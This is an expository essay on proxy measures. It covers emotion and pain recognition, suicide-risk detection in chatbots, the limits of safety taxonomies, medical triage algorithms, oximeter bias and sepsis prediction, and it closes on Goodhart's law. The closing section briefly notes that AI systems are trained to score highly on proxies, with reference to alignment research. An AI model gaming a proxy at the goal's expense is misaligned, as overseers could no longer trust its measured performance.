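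How often a scowling person is angry remains largely unknown, because most studies do not report how often an expression appears without the emotion. Two studies of winning judo fighters looked for the smile that wrinkles the corners of the eyes, which many psychologists regard as a sign of real happiness. It appeared on 8 of 55 winners in one study and 25 of 119 in the other, and contact with an audience predicted it better than the happiness the fighters reported. Barrett and colleagues concluded that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance, but not consistently enough for anyone to infer a person's emotion from their face.

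Researchers who defend the idea of common emotional expressions think this conclusion is too pessimistic. In the meta-analysis *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021) estimated that emotions came with their full predicted expression 13% of the time on average, or 23% if partial expressions also counted. The correlation between the strength of the emotion and the strength of the expression was 0.30. They took these results as evidence against a reliable link. A published reply, *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), draws the opposite conclusion from the same data. It points out that the association is larger than 76% of the pooled effects reported in personality and social psychology, and argues that it would be larger still if the meta-analysis had not excluded some relevant studies.

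Both sides can be right because they are answering different questions. A correlation of 0.30 is good evidence that emotions affect faces. But at that correlation, expression accounts for only about 9% of the variation in reported emotion (0.30 squared), which is far too little to judge what one person is feeling.

The study by Cowen and colleagues, some of whom work for the emotion-measurement company Hume AI, shows the same difference on a much larger scale. They collected 45,231 webcam recordings of people reacting to 2,185 short videos. When they averaged the faces of everyone who had watched a video, their predictions of the average reported experience had a correlation of 0.70 in the United States and 0.80 in Japan. With a single person's recording, the correlations fell to 0.26 and 0.14. Even these lower figures are for predicting the average viewer's experience, not that of the person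 on camera, and participants had been told to use their faces expressively. A school could not safely use such software to find an upset pupil, though a film studio could probably use it to learn which scenes upset audiences.

Labels from actors can also be unreliable. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions* analysed photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios. Of 13 emotions, the actors portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with even moderate consistency. Observers also judged the same face differently once they had read the scenario.

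General distress may be easier to detect than a specific emotion. In a 1983 experiment, researchers gave babies a cookie, took it away and interpreted the resulting scowls as anger. Members of the team later decided that the scowls indicated general distress or displeasure. A carer often needs to know only that something is wrong, and can then look for the cause.

### Pain in people who cannot report it

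Automated pain assessment is the strongest case for reading inner states from faces. *Faces of Pain in Dementia* explains that self-reports are often unreliable in advanced dementia, so carers have to rely on observation. Carers may also underestimate the pain they see, which is one reason to automate part of the assessment.

PainChek, an Australian app, assesses pain using a three-second scan of the face and a checklist completed by a carer. *Evaluation of the psychometric properties of PainChek in older general hospital patients* describes the scoring. The software looks for nine facial features of pain and gives a point for each. The carer then checks for 33 signs in the person's voice, movement, behaviour, activity and body. A total of 0 to 6 counts as no pain, 7 to 11 as mild, 12 to 15 as moderate and 16 to 42 as severe. The carer's observations account for up to 33 of the 42 points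 and the facial scan for at most 9, so a patient who showed every facial sign and no others would register only mild pain.

Mak, Burack and colleagues (2025), in *The PainChek® Pain Assessment Tool*, tested the app on 103 residents of American nursing homes with moderate to severe cognitive impairment. One rater used PainChek while another used the Abbey Pain Scale, a paper checklist, and neither knew the other's result. They agreed in 92.7% of cases with no pain, 69.1% with mild pain, 75% with moderate pain and 83.3% with severe pain. Agreement was weakest for mild pain, which is also the easiest to overlook. Two of the five researchers work for PainChek.

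The same two people helped write an earlier British study, *Evaluation of the Psychometric Properties of PainChek® in UK Aged Care Residents* (Babicova, Cross and colleagues, 2021). It collected 302 paired assessments from only 22 residents, or about 14 each, so it provides little evidence of how well the app would work on a wider range of faces.

Both studies used the Abbey scale as their reference, which is itself a proxy, so when PainChek and the Abbey scale disagree about mild pain, nobody knows which is wrong. *Psychometric properties of pain measurements for people living with dementia*, a systematic review, found very good evidence that different raters get similar results with the Abbey scale, but limited evidence for the scale overall.

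Infants cannot report pain either, and PainChek has a version for them. Researchers can film a vaccination and compare the pain reading with the time of the injection, which is a better check than an observer's opinion. The timing doesn't establish how much the needle hurt, though, and a hungry or startled baby may make a similar face.

Despite these weaknesses, pain tools are easier to justify than most emotion recognition, because the alternative is often an unaided guess and a carer who doubts the score can examine the patient. The main danger is that busy care home staff will treat a low score as proof that a resident is comfortable.

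PainChek relies on the carer to assess the voice. Other software measures pitch, loudness, speed and pauses, and learns which combinations go with labels such as "angry" or "distressed". Like face-reading software, it has too few trustworthy labels to learn from, and it may miss a despairing person who speaks slowly and flatly.

### Suicide risk in text

Text has an advantage over faces and voices because people can write down how they feel. According to *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), OpenAI scans ChatGPT conversations for possible harm using tools that include classifiers, reasoning models and blocklists. Trained staff then read flagged conversations in context. OpenAI also trains the chatbot to recognise signs of distress and respond, for example by recommending a crisis line.

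Both tasks need an operational definition. OpenAI writes detailed guides to what counts as a sign of trouble and what a good answer looks like. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported how common these signs were and how well an updated version of its GPT-5 model responded:

| | Suicide and self-harm | Psychosis or mania | Emotional reliance on ChatGPT |
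|---|---|---|---|
| Users showing signs in a given week | 0.15% | 0.07% | 0.15% |
| Messages showing signs | 0.05% | 0.01% | 0.03% |
| Acceptable answers in a hard test, previous GPT-5 | 77% | 27% | 50% |
| Acceptable answers in the same test, updated GPT-5 | 91% | 92% | 97% |
| Reduction in bad answers compared with GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians | 52% | 39% | 42% |

The user figure for suicide covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. OpenAI calls these initial estimates and warns that small changes in measurement could alter them a lot. They also depend on OpenAI's own detection methods, so they exclude anyone whose distress those methods miss.

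Automated graders marked an answer "acceptable" if it complied with OpenAI's guides. When clinicians judged responses themselves, they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. A score of 91% therefore measures compliance with one company's view of good practice, and experts often disagree about what good practice is. The test conversations were deliberately difficult, so the failure rate in ordinary use should be lower than 9%.

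Long conversations have been a particular weakness. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) admitted that the company's safeguards could weaken as a conversation went on, and that a classifier sometimes let harmful answers through because it underestimated their severity. Two months later, OpenAI reported more than 95% reliability in a new test of long conversations.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a later attempt to catch risk that builds gradually. ChatGPT can now draw on short notes, kept for a limited time, about worrying remarks in earlier chats. Safe responses on suicide and self-harm improved by 50% in long single conversations, and by 39% across several conversations with GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model. OpenAI did not publish the rates before and after the change, so the remaining failure rate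 is unknown.

### Rare outcomes and false alarms

Suppose 0.15% of ChatGPT's 900 million users really express suicidal plans or intent in a given week, which NPR calculates would be 1.35 million people. Even an impressive detector, one that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged only 1% of other users, would flag about 1.2 million people correctly and 9 million wrongly, so only 12% of its flags would be right. For half of its flags to be right, it could wrongly flag no more than about one in 740 other users.

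OpenAI accepts that it must tolerate some false positives to find a useful share of these conversations. Raising the threshold would reduce false positives, but it would first miss the people who express themselves least clearly.

Even a perfect detector of suicidal talk would predict suicide badly. The World Health Organization estimates that about 727,000 people died by suicide in 2021, or roughly nine in every 100,000. At that rate, about 1,600 of ChatGPT's users would die by suicide in an average week, compared with 1.35 million who express plans or intent. Some of the 1,600 would never have mentioned it to the chatbot. This gap is a strong reason not to treat a flag as a prediction of death, but it is no reason to ignore the people flagged, most of whom probably need some kind of help.

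Distress is even harder to detect in people who conceal it. Rottenberg hid hers from everyone who knew her but described it to a chatbot, so her messages revealed more than a therapist could see. If someone also hides it from the chatbot, there is no text from which to detect it. Others mention it only indirectly, as children who are being harmed often do.

### What a child discloses

*Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (Egal and Taskin, 2026) opens with an imagined girl who asks a chatbot for help with her volcano homework. She mentions that her arm has been sore since the night before and that her mother's boyfriend loses his temper when she makes mistakes. Research on child abuse has found that children often disclose harm this way, a little at a time and while talking about something else. They may say it happened to a friend, or take it back.

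Egal and Taskin checked whether safety systems have a category for such a remark. They examined 17 published taxonomies, the lists of harms that developers use to build classifiers and tests. Of the 144 categories they could code, out of 174, 104 concerned what the model produces, 25 concerned the user's intentions, and only 15 concerned the user's own situation. Ten of those 15 were about harm from the AI system itself, such as emotional dependency. None covered harm that another person was inflicting on the user. Even a category called "Domestic Harm, Neglect & Home Instability" covers only what the chatbot may say about such homes.

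The coding depends on how each definition is worded, and some of these classifiers also screen what users write, so the girl's message might trigger a category for violence. But Egal and Taskin point out that the classifiers they audited exist to block, filter or refuse, and blocking her message would make matters worse. OpenAI's internal guides, which were not part of the audit, do describe the user's state. But the areas OpenAI reported on in 2025 were the user's own mental health and attachment to the chatbot, not abuse by others.

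The researchers then sent five invented messages to six chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. None of the 30 responses included the kind of open question that child-interviewing specialists recommend, such as asking the child to say more about what happened. When the child reported a friend's abuse and asked how to keep it secret, all six chatbots recognised the harm and refused to help conceal it. None did as well when the child mentioned harm to herself during homework.

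The test was small, and two researchers scored the responses themselves. They initially agreed on 24 of the 30, and all six disagreements were about the message concerning the friend, so the result for that message, which was the most encouraging, is the least certain. The failure on the homework message is better supported and fits the audit, since developers seldom train or test for a category they have not named.

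Adding the category would bring back false alarms. Children often complain that a parent shouted at them, and a sensitive detector would flag thousands of ordinary complaints. Egal and Taskin therefore ask for an evaluation category that companies would have to report on, rather than a detector. That seems right, because a chatbot can ask a gentle question without first deciding that abuse happened.

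### What follows a flag

A detector whose flags are right 12% of the time is good enough for deciding when to display a helpline number. The people it flags wrongly lose a few seconds, and some of them may find the number useful later. But a helpline message achieves little by itself. ChatGPT recommended the American crisis line to Rottenberg, and nobody knows whether she contacted it. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that people who intend to die need contact with a person trained to assess them.

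Human reviewers cannot check every flag. At one minute each, the 10 million weekly flags in the example would require about 4,250 full-time reviewers. A company with a small team must set a much higher threshold for sending a case to review than for showing a helpline message, so its reviewers will miss more people in distress.

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets an adult nominate a friend or relative in advance. If the software detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person, and a reviewer then decides whether to send the notice, ideally within an hour. The notice gives the general reason for concern but no transcript. Because the user has chosen the recipient, a false alarm should do less harm than one sent to a stranger.

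Few people will benefit from the feature unless they know it exists. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) found that ChatGPT did not mention the feature to a new user during set-up, and that the feature did not work in voice conversations. Jennifer Lockman, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention clinic, said that people seriously thinking about suicide tend to believe they are a burden, so they may be reluctant to nominate anyone.

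Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's may also receive an alert if reviewers see signs of acute distress. This will often help, but if a parent is causing the distress, even a correct alert could put the child in more danger than no alert.

Police involvement carries the greatest risk. Officers can save someone who is about to die, but an unexpected visit can also frighten a person in crisis or turn violent. In August 2025 OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. It does notify the police of imminent and credible threats to other people. The self-harm policy is defensible because a flag that is usually wrong cannot justify sending officers to someone's home. But some correct flags will lead only to a recommendation that the user ignores.

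### Europe's ban at work and school

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions. Companies that break the rule risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. An employer or teacher who wrongly concludes that someone is angry or unstable can damage that person's career or education, and the person can hardly refuse to be watched. The Act's preamble cites this imbalance of power. It also criticises the technology for limited reliability, lack of specificity and poor generalisation. Barrett and colleagues applied much the same criteria.

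The ban has an exception for medical and safety purposes. The European Commission interprets it narrowly in its guidelines, so an employer cannot justify general monitoring of staff stress levels as a safety measure. The Act treats pain and fatigue as physical states, not emotions, so the ban does not cover pain assessment in hospitals or systems that detect a drowsy driver.

The Commission also reads the ban as covering only inferences from biometric data, such as faces, voices and typing rhythm. The ban stops a call centre from using voice analysis to track anger in its employees, but not in its customers. It stops a school from using cameras to find unhappy pupils, but not from scanning their written messages for the same purpose. Treating text differently makes some sense because people have more control over their words than over their faces, but a pupil whom the software wrongly flags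 may face the same questions either way.

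## Medical need: triage scores and the measurements behind them

Pain, which European law lets hospitals score by machine, is one of many signs that staff consider in triage. They use triage to decide who gets care first, or at all, when there are not enough nurses, beds or hours for everyone. Most people would agree that care should go to those in greatest need, but "need" can mean severity (how ill someone is), urgency (how soon they will come to harm without treatment) or capacity to benefit (how much difference treatment would make).

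Three invented patients have different medical needs. Ada, 84, has advanced heart failure. She is very ill and will probably get worse within days, and treatment can only make her more comfortable. Ben, 30, is healthy but has half severed a finger and will lose it unless a surgeon operates within hours. Carla, 55, has diabetes and high blood pressure, both badly controlled. Nothing will happen to her this week, but a year of regular help could prevent kidney failure.

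| Meaning of need | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Ada | Carla | Ben |
| Urgency | Ben | Ada | Carla |
| Capacity to benefit | Carla | Ben | Ada |

No measurement can establish which ranking is right. An emergency department has good reason to start with Ben, because Carla can wait. A programme that offers a year of nursing support should probably choose Carla. Ada ranks last for benefit because benefit is counted in years of health. Someone who cared more about relieving suffering might put her first.

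### Cost as a label for need

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra nursing and more appointments. Places are scarce and should go to the people who would benefit most. But nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the programme, so health systems assume that the sickest patients benefit most. Software developers then use the money spent on a patient's care, which insurers already record, as a proxy for sickness. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) showed that using this proxy disadvantaged Black patients.

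A widely used commercial product scored 43,539 white and 6,079 Black patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The software used a patient's insurance claims from one year, but not their race, to predict their total cost in the next. The hospital automatically put forward patients in the top 3% of scores and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile. At the cut-off for the top 3%, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

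Checking the software's accuracy would not have revealed this, because it predicted costs about equally well for both groups. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients' care went on to cost $35,541 on average and white patients' care $34,059. But Black patients' care cost about $1,801 a year less than that of white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so at the same cost, Black patients were sicker on average. All the patients had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poorer patients may struggle to reach a clinic or take time off work, and that distrust of doctors or discrimination by them may also reduce the care Black patients receive.

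Suppose each chronic condition leads to $3,000 of spending a year for a white patient and $2,400 for a Black patient. A white patient with four conditions and a Black patient with five would each cost $12,000 a year. A model that predicted spending perfectly would give them the same score.

The researchers then trained three new models on the same kind of data, changing only the label. "Avoidable" cost covers emergency visits and hospital stays. The table describes the patients each model placed in its top 3%.

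| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models predict reasonably well by ordinary measures, yet the share of Black patients nearly doubles from the first to the last. A more widely quoted figure from the research is that removing the bias would raise the Black share of automatic referrals from 17.7% to 46.5%. That figure came from a simulation that replaced healthier white patients with sicker Black patients, using illness recorded during the year being predicted. A real model would not have that information in advance, so the last model's 26.7% is a better guide to what a new label can achieve.

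The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and confirmed the bias. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health with cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

The new label probably still understates illness among people with poor access to care, because it counts diagnosed chronic conditions and people who seldom see a doctor have fewer diagnoses. It also measures severity rather than capacity to benefit. Ada and Carla could have the same number of conditions, though the programme would do far more for Carla.

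Comparing the scores with patients' blood tests, separately for each race, is a check of construct validity, and the software failed it. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that a conventional check of construct validity would have approved cost as a measure, which may be true if the check only tests whether cost is well recorded and predictable.

Doctors corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health would have raised the Black share to 29.2%. Those patients had 7.6% of all active chronic conditions, while the patients who enrolled had 3.3%. These simulated choices ignored practical limits on enrolment, such as which clinics took part, so some of the gap is not the doctors' fault. The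 doctors had also seen information prompted by the software, so the comparison does not show how they would have chosen without it.

### Pulse oximeters and skin colour

Even with a better label, a triage score can be wrong if the instrument supplying its data is faulty. A pulse oximeter, usually clipped to a finger, shines red and infrared light through the skin and estimates how much of the blood's haemoglobin is carrying oxygen. Skin pigment can alter how much light gets through and make the reading too high. *The Silent Saboteur*, a teaching case for doctors, describes how a hospital may send a Black patient home with a reading of 92% when their true oxygen level is low enough for admission.

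In 2020, doctors at the University of Michigan and their colleagues published a comparison of oximeter readings with arterial blood samples taken within ten minutes of each other. They counted how often the blood sample showed less than 88% oxygen when the oximeter read 92% to 96%, a range that would reassure most doctors. Among 1,609 patients receiving extra oxygen at the Michigan hospital, this happened in 3.6% of those oximeter readings from white patients and 11.7% of those from Black patients. Among 8,392 intensive care patients at 178 hospitals, the figures were 6.2% and 17.0%.

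Adjusting the Michigan rates for age, sex and the state of patients' circulation barely changed them. But doctors mainly take arterial blood from patients they are worried about, so the rates would probably be lower among everyone who wears an oximeter.

Later research has mostly found the same pattern, though the size of the gap varies. *Association of Race With Pulse Oximetry Accuracy in Hospitalized Children* reports hidden low oxygen in 9.6% of readings from Black children and 5.8% of those from white children. *A review of the effect of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy* includes a study of 26,603 intensive care patients with rates of 3.6% for white patients, 6.2% for Black patients and 6.6% for Asian and American Indian patients. *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients* finds the same problem among American veterans on general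 wards. It also cites a study that found no significant difference but included only 19 Black adults.

Most of this research uses self-reported race as a proxy for skin colour, because hospitals do not record skin colour. It can therefore show that Black patients face more errors on average, but not how quickly the error grows as skin gets darker.

It is harder to show how much harm the errors cause. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, a review of the research, found fairly consistent evidence that patients with hidden low oxygen fared worse, but not enough evidence for firm conclusions about racial differences in harm. Very sick patients may be more likely both to have misleading readings and to die, so misleading readings can be associated with death even when they don't delay treatment.

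The oximeter is probably still an improvement for Black patients, because without it staff would have to judge by a patient's breathing and by blueness in the lips or nails, which is difficult to see in dark skin. In Michigan, its area under the curve (AUC) for detecting low oxygen was 0.84 for Black patients and 0.89 for white patients. The AUC is the probability that a test ranks a random person with a condition as more likely to have it than a random person without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

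The US Food and Drug Administration requires manufacturers to report results for demographic subgroups when they apply to sell a device. In January 2025 it published draft guidance that recommends larger oximeter trials with a wider range of skin tones. Such guidance is not binding and would not correct the devices already in hospitals. In the meantime, staff can reduce the danger by doing a blood test when a patient seems ill and the oximeter reads 92%, much as a shop asks for identification when a customer's estimated age is 22.

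### An alert for sepsis

Vital signs also feed software that warns staff about sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Early treatment can save lives, but the first symptoms are vague. Sepsis accounts for a third of hospital deaths in the United States, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). In 2018 Epic, whose software holds the medical records of more than half of American patients, released a model that calculates each hospital patient's risk several times an hour.

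*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The model's AUC was 0.63, while Epic's own documents gave 0.76 to 0.83. At the hospital's threshold, the model flagged 6,971 stays but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67%. Only 12% of the flagged stays involved sepsis.

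Staff had already treated most of the patients it did find. Of the 843 correct flags, 183 were for patients who had not received antibiotics in time. The hospital would have had to check about 38 flagged patients to find each of these.

Epic told Fierce Healthcare (*Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*) that the analysis had left out the tuning that should come before use. It also said the threshold was low, which suited a team that wanted to flag more patients. Raising the threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model already missed 67% of cases and would then have missed more.

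Epic made a better point when it told TechTarget that the model is meant to find patients clinicians might miss, and that it would probably have found those 183. If a nurse needs five minutes to check each flagged patient, nurses would spend about three hours for each such patient found. That seems a reasonable use of time if earlier antibiotics help and staff still take an alert seriously after dozens of false ones.

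Epic and the researchers had also measured different things. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepts that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but objects that the company defined sepsis by billing codes. A hospital bill may show that a patient had sepsis, but it's a poor guide to when the sepsis began, and an early warning has to come before then.

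A 2024 Michigan study of 77,000 adults, nearly 5% of whom had sepsis, shows how much the timing of the model's scores matters. The AUC was 0.87 when the researchers included scores from the whole hospital stay, 0.62 when they used only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53 when they used only scores from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. A culture order or an antibiotic usually means that a doctor already suspects an infection. The model had apparently learned to detect this suspicion, which is an excellent proxy for sepsis but useless as a warning to a doctor who already suspects it.

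The model also performed poorly in some settings outside Michigan. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in external tests. Research on nine hospitals, described in the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, found that the model did worse where sepsis was more common and patients had more illnesses, which is also where staff could most use help.

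### What the new version improved

Epic released version 2 of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, and hospitals can train it on their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey et al., 2026) compared it with version 1 in 227,091 hospital visits across four health systems. Version 2 did better at all four, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1.

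Much of this performance remained, with an AUC of 0.80 to 0.90, when the researchers used only scores from before staff had ordered antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test (another blood test for suspected sepsis). When version 2 correctly flagged a patient, it typically did so 1.4 to 7.1 hours before unaided clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis, depending on the health system.

It still raised many false alarms. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis within 12 hours. The right threshold also varied widely, from a score of 14 in Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many cases or overwhelm its nurses.

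The 60% figure also leaves out some of the hardest patients. Version 2 needs a blood count to give a reliable score in the first hour, so Wong and colleagues excluded people who developed sepsis in that hour and had no blood count. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases in Michigan. If the software missed all of them, it would have caught about 42% of cases there.

The choice of definition can change the results even when the software and patients stay the same. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran version 2 silently during 198,494 visits to the Mass General Brigham hospitals and compared its scores with three standard definitions:

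| Definition | Main use | Visits with sepsis | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research | 2.9% | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | Reports on hospital quality | 1.2% | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 |

A vendor could quote 0.94 and a critic 0.85 for the same scores. Dutta and colleagues also found that the AUC for Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they used only scores from before the first lactate test. Using only scores from before cultures or antibiotics made no difference. Version 2 may therefore still rely partly on clinicians' suspicion, at least in those hospitals.

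Another problem is that the Sepsis-3 definition counts a patient as having sepsis only if staff ordered cultures and antibiotics. If the software correctly flags a patient whose infection nobody recognises, the evaluation records a false alarm, because staff never placed those orders. Evaluations based on this definition can show that software detects sepsis sooner than staff do, but not that it finds patients whom staff never notice.

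### Software and the emergency department's triage

The Mass General Brigham figures also allow a rough comparison with ordinary triage. Nurses sort emergency patients by the Emergency Severity Index, which ranks them from those who need immediate care to those who can wait. The two most urgent levels contained about 31% of the visits in the published breakdown and 62% of the sepsis cases. At a threshold chosen to balance false alarms and missed cases, version 2 flagged about 21% of all visits and caught 82% of the sepsis cases, typically 3.4 hours before the patient met the definition of sepsis.

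The software therefore caught more cases with fewer flags, but the comparison is unfair to the nurses. A nurse makes one judgement within minutes of the patient's arrival and has to consider heart attacks, strokes and injuries as well as sepsis. Version 2 screens only for sepsis and can change its score every 15 minutes as test results come in. Some of the patients developed sepsis long after triage, and the 82% includes people who never came through the emergency department.

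Nurses also rarely made the most dangerous mistake, as only 30 of the 25,534 patients they considered "less urgent" had sepsis. The software was worst at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without it in the group who needed immediate care, with an AUC of 0.74, compared with 0.88 in the much larger "urgent" group. It might therefore be most useful for monitoring people in the middle of the queue, who can deteriorate while staff are busy with someone else.

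It is not known whether this would save lives. Neither of the 2026 evaluations was designed to measure the effect on deaths, and in Boston the clinicians did not see the scores. A hospital could find out by showing the scores to some teams but not others and comparing how their patients fare. It would also need to count the harm to people without sepsis, including unnecessary antibiotics and longer waits for patients like Ben.

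### Knee pain and the radiologist's grade

The human judgement used as the reference standard is sometimes the weakest part of the measurement. Radiologists grade knee arthritis from X-rays on a scale that doctors developed decades ago in white British populations. Black patients in the United States report much more knee pain than white patients with the same grade. Many researchers have inferred that the extra pain comes from outside the knee, for example from stress, but it could also come from knee damage that the grade does not capture.

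To test this, a team of American computer scientists, economists and a doctor trained a neural network on 25,049 knee X-rays from 2,877 patients and published the results in 2021. The team used the pain that patients reported in that knee as the label, instead of the usual radiologist's grade. They then tested the network on 11,320 X-rays from 1,295 other patients.

Black patients' pain scores on a standard questionnaire were on average 10.6 points worse than other patients'. Among patients with the same radiologist's grade, the gap was still 9.7 points, so the grade accounted for only 9% of it. Among patients with the same score from the network, the gap fell to 6.1 points, so the network's score accounted for 43%. Some of the unexplained pain seems to come from features of the knee that are visible on an X-ray but missing from the grade.

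The network predicted pain better than the grade did even among patients of the same race, so its advantage did not come only from recognising race in the X-ray and predicting more pain for Black patients. When the team removed all Black patients from the training set, the network's predictions accounted for much less of the racial gap than those of networks trained on equally large but diverse sets.

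If the developers had judged the network by its agreement with radiologists, they would have counted its most useful findings as errors. They could judge it by patients' own reports of pain instead because people with bad knees, unlike many people with advanced dementia, can usually say how much they hurt.

The network still predicts an individual's pain poorly. It explained 16% of the variation in reported pain, compared with 10% for the radiologist's grade, and the team could not determine which features of the knee it used. Reported pain is also a proxy, since two people with equally painful knees may answer a questionnaire differently.

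The grade affects treatment because surgeons are more likely to replace a knee that looks badly damaged. The team simulated a rule that offered surgery to patients with severe pain and a severe X-ray. Replacing the radiologist's grade with the network's score would have raised the share of Black patients' knees that qualified from 11% to 22%. These patients may well be in as much pain as people who already get surgery, but no trial has shown that they would benefit as much from a new knee.

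## When people or AI systems optimise against the proxy

Knowing how software will grade a knee X-ray doesn't change how the knee looks, but many other proxies rely on things people can change, such as clothes, answers, phones and routes home. Developers also train AI systems to score highly on proxies. The British economist Charles Goodhart, after whom Goodhart's law is named, wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" (quoted in *Embedded Agency*, 2019).

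### Four forms of Goodhart's law

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four ways a proxy can fail under optimisation. They imagine a regulator who cares about a goal but can observe only a metric, and who accepts every case where the metric exceeds a threshold.

In the regressional form, selecting high scores also selects errors. A hospital that enrols the patients with the highest predicted costs in a nursing programme will get some who are very ill and some who merely had an expensive year. Let X be how ill a patient is, let Z be noise that has nothing to do with illness, and let the score be P = X + Z. If X and Z are independent, normally distributed and centred on zero, the expected illness of a patient who scores p is p multiplied by the covariance of X and P, divided by the variance of P. Because Z is independent of X, that covariance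 is just the variance of X. The variance of P is the sum of the two variances, so

expected X when P is p = p × Var(X) / [Var(X) + Var(Z)]

If the variances are equal, the answer is half of p. This also follows from symmetry, since X and Z then behave identically and each contribute half of the score on average. A patient who scores 4 should then be about 2 points more ill than average, or only 1 point if the noise has three times the variance of the illness.

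Illness still rises with the score, so starting at the top of the list makes sense, but the patients there will be less ill than their scores suggest. *Embedded Agency* describes this as the easiest form to beat, because anyone who knows the two variances can discount the scores. But a discount that halves every score leaves their order unchanged, so the same patients get the places.

Normally distributed noise is a mild assumption. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the outcome depends on how often very large errors occur. They distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, under which optimising the measure further eventually stops helping the goal, from a strong one, under which it harms the goal. Long-tailed errors, where huge mistakes are rare but not negligible, make the strong law more likely to apply.

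The extremal form occurs when selection reaches cases unlike those in which anyone checked the relationship between the proxy and the target. Suppose that, among people who use one to four phones a year, those who use more are more likely to be militants. A man who uses forty probably repairs phones for a living, but a score that rises with each phone would put him at the top of the list of suspects.

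*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives a condition that would rule out such surprises. If the proxy is within ε of the true value for every available option, the option with the highest proxy value is at most 2ε worse than the best one. At worst, the proxy overrates the chosen option by ε and underrates the best option by ε. But a small error on a test set doesn't guarantee this bound, because the test set may not include any phone repairers.

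In the causal form, the people running the system break the link between the proxy and what it stands for. Epic's first sepsis model had apparently learned to use blood culture orders as a predictor, since doctors place them when they already suspect an infection. If a hospital made cultures routine for every patient, an order would no longer indicate that suspicion. Websites broke the link more crudely by removing the refusal button from the first page of their cookie banners, which raises recorded consent without making anyone more willing to be tracked.

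In the adversarial form, someone with their own aims exploits the proxy, such as a 14-year-old who passes an age check with an older sister's ID. Manheim and Garrabrant count the "cobra effect" as adversarial. It is named after a possibly legendary scheme in colonial India, in which British officials paid a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it.

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be very useful, and that the regressional form doesn't seem to be what Goodhart meant. Both objections are fair. Regressional errors occur even if nobody reacts to the measure. But the two forms are still worth separating, because a statistician can correct for noise without knowing what anyone wants, whereas predicting how people will respond to a detector requires some idea of their motives.

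### When it pays to change a feature

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) treats the problem as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a classifier. Contestant studies it and may change his features before he is classified, which takes money or effort. Jury's goal is to classify Contestant correctly according to his original features. The paper gives the example of the number of books in a child's home, which predicts success at school. If schools selected pupils on that basis, parents could fill an attic with books nobody reads.

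Contestant receives 1 if Jury accepts him and −1 if Jury rejects him, so he gains 2 by turning a rejection into an acceptance. He changes his features if a change costing less than 2 would get him accepted. More generally, people change a feature when the benefit exceeds the cost.

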